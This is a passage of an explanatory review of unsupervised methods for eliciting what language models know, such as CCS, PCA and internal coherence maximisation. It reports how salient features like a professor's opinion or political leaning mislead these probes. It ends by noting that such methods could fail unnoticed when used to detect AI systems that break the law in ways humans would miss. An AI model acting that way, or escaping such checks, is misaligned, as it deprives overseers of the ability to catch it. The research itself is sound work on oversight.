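| Claims, plain prompt | 81% | 66% | 66% | 66% | 65% |
| Claims, "Professor Smith" prompt | 81% | 79% | 79% | 76% | 76% |

Cluster normalisation helped a lot with the random words. With Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but not PCA. Alice's opinion was also a weaker distraction than in the earlier study. Only a few CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed it, and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result with the anti-capitalist Alice on any of three models.

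In the last row, the prompt presented the answers as those of a careful professor, which raised accuracy with or without cluster normalisation. Laurito and colleagues attribute this to the difference between a model's own knowledge and that of a character it simulates, a distinction their method does not address. Salience could also explain the increase. A probe trained with labels scored 81% under both prompts, so the representation evidently contained the answers in both cases, but mentioning the professor may have made them easier to find without labels.

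### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a set of labels instead of a direction in the representation. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), gives every set of labels D a score:

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

The first part, mutual predictability, is high if the language model can predict the label yᵢ of each example xᵢ from the other labelled examples. The constant α sets its weight. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels predictable, so the second part subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct.

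Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long. ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an example and give it the label that the model considers most likely, given the other labelled examples.
2. Fix any contradictions this creates.
3. Keep the change if it raises the score. Otherwise keep it with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in score and T is a temperature that gradually falls.

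With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 10 has a 37% chance of being accepted in the first round and about a 0.04% chance in the thousandth. The search can therefore move away from a poor set of labels more easily in the early rounds.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on the labels that ICM produced:

| Task | Trained on human or correct labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
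| Is a solution to an arithmetic problem correct? | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is an answer true? (common misconceptions) | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% | not tested |

People were right about the blog posts only 60% of the time, so ICM recovered an ability that human labels would have hidden. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which scored replies during the training of an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. These scores came from another reward model, so this result is less direct than the accuracies in the table.

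To find the limits of ICM, Wen and colleagues built a task it could not solve. They imagined a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and created pairs of poems in which only one did. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can't elicit a concept that isn't salient to the model.

This failure was inevitable, because nothing in the poems or the prompt revealed the user's preference. The archivist who wants photographs grouped by age has the same problem if the algorithm receives only the photographs. The test doesn't show what ICM does when the prompt names the right feature but another one is more salient.

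Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to the objection by Farquhar and colleagues. It excludes arbitrary labels, since a model can't predict them from one another. But labels that follow a character's opinion are also highly predictable, and they can satisfy the rule about contradictions. For example, if a professor endorses one of two answers, labelling that answer "true" and the other "false" is consistent.

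*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that ICM and several related methods all optimise, exactly or approximately, the joint likelihood of a model's answers, and that they succeed when the model's prior expectations are close to the process that generated the data. A model that expects people to agree with professors would meet this condition on ordinary text, but not on a dataset where the professor is right only half the time.

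### When the prompt names the less salient feature

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wide range of methods on such data. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. The methods included CCS, PCA and bootstrapped prompting, in which a model labels examples, then relabels them with those labels in its prompt. They did not test ICM, but bootstrapped prompting produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation.

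In the first experiment, the model saw one correct and one incorrect solution to an arithmetic problem. The researchers then added one of three features, always favouring or altering a solution chosen at random:

| Added feature | How it appeared | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The prompt said that a professor had given the same answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
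| Punctuation | The solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points |
| Tense | The solution was in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it was the most salient of the three. A method could show a drop of this size even if it followed him only some of the time. For example, if a method is normally right 80% of the time and copies the professor on a third of the questions, its accuracy falls to about 70%. His opinion would normally be good evidence about the answer, which may be one reason the model represents it strongly.

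The second experiment used short political statements labelled for factual accuracy and political leaning, with no correlation between the two labels. Every method's predictions tracked leaning, as they should, when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing. But when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the predictions still agreed more closely with leaning than with accuracy for nearly every method, except those that combined many PCA directions.

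The result was similar for comments from a news site. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, the predictions of every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

Kwon and colleagues had more success grouping images by written criteria, where the later steps used only descriptions that focused on the criterion. In language models, the prompt also affects the representation, but the representation still includes political leaning, and the methods have no labels to mark that feature as irrelevant.

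In another test, which used a model with 70 billion parameters, Canavan and colleagues mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. They hoped that the methods would be uncertain about the opinions, but most were about as confident about them as about the arithmetic. Their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), reports that some methods had only learned to separate arithmetic from politics, and that bootstrapped prompting marked all liberal answers as correct. Separating the two sources resembles PubMedCLIP's grouping of X-rays by archive. The researchers admit that mixing arithmetic and political questions in this way is unrealistic.

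The normalisation step can also remove the difference between true and false. If every claim in the training data is correct, the "Yes" versions are all true and the "No" versions all false, so subtracting each group's mean removes that difference too. Correcting for colour would similarly remove the difference between cats and dogs if all the cats were in colour and all the dogs in greyscale. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse when all the arithmetic solutions in the training data were correct. But they did as well as usual or better when all the solutions were wrong, which this argument doesn't explain.

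### Ensembles and labels from easier tasks

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more robust. The first combines up to 256 probes, either random or principal components, in the hope that some follow truth even if the most salient one doesn't. The probes must be weighted, and consensus weighting does this by adding them one at a time and reversing any that disagrees with the current combination on more than half of the examples. This prevents the probes from cancelling out, but it provides no way to distinguish a majority that follows truth from one that follows leaning.

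The second uses labels from an easier task, comparing numbers, where people can check the answers. These labels can train a probe directly, add a term to the CCS loss, or set the weights in an ensemble. In the ensemble, a probe that ranks every true comparison above every false one gets e⁵ (about 148) times the weight of a probe at chance. If one of 256 probes were perfect and the rest were at chance, the perfect probe would have 37% of the total weight.

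These methods sometimes helped, but none was reliable. Ensembles of principal components tracked accuracy on the political statements but did not track explicitness on the news comments. Easy labels alone were not enough either, perhaps because they were for number comparisons, which contain no politics. Such labels can show that a probe detects true comparisons, but not whether it will track accuracy or political leaning when the two conflict.

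Cluster normalisation didn't noticeably improve CCS or PCA on the arithmetic problems that included a professor's opinion. Alice's opinion was always one of two words, which a clustering algorithm could easily separate. The professor gave a different number for every problem, so clustering may not have separated the problems by which solution he favoured.

Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the model, and they ran most of their tests on a small model. Size may matter, since Wen and colleagues found that ICM matched training on correct labels with a 70-billion-parameter model but fell somewhat short with an 8-billion-parameter one. Truth could be more salient in a stronger model, but the model might also represent other people's opinions more clearly.

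### Would stricter consistency conditions help?

CCS requires only that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, but truth obeys many other rules. For example, if "A and B" is true, then A and B must each be true. The "banana" feature would fail this test. There is no similar test for cats and dogs, because no law of logic connects the animal in one photograph to the animal in another.

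Farquhar and colleagues agree that stricter consistency conditions would probably exclude features as trivial as a random word, but doubt that they would isolate a model's own knowledge. A coherent person's beliefs obey the same rules whether or not they are true. To predict text from the internet, a language model needs information about what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, so it probably represents many such sets of beliefs. Burns has argued that these features would be few enough to list and that the right one could then be picked out, while Farquhar and colleagues expect too many. None of the experiments here settles this, and Canavan and colleagues list more sophisticated consistency conditions as an approach they did not test.

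### What a few trusted labels can do

As with the colour clusters, a few labels can rule out features unrelated to truth. Each such feature has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching 20 correct labels, so 20 labels would probably rule out all of them, even if there were 1,000. In the experiment above, political leaning was unrelated to accuracy, so a few fact-checked statements would have exposed a probe that tracked political leaning.

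Features that track people's beliefs are harder to eliminate because beliefs are correlated with truth. If someone is right 95% of the time, a feature that tracks their opinions has a 36% chance of matching all 20 labels. If people can label only the questions they answer correctly, human opinion matches the truth on every labelled example, and the labels can't separate the two, as when colour and animal coincide. Methods that learn several candidate rules, such as DivDis and ACE, could find questions on which the rules disagree, but someone still has to know the right answer to at least one of those questions to choose between the rules.

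This last step is easy with the photographs, because anyone can look at a colour photograph of a dog and say what it shows. For a question beyond human ability, nobody may know the answer. Farquhar and colleagues add that there is no well-defined way to label what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows, and that a model may not have a single feature for truth that is separate from the beliefs it can simulate. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could therefore score well on benchmarks and then fail without anyone noticing, for example when people use it to detect AI systems that break the law in ways humans would miss.
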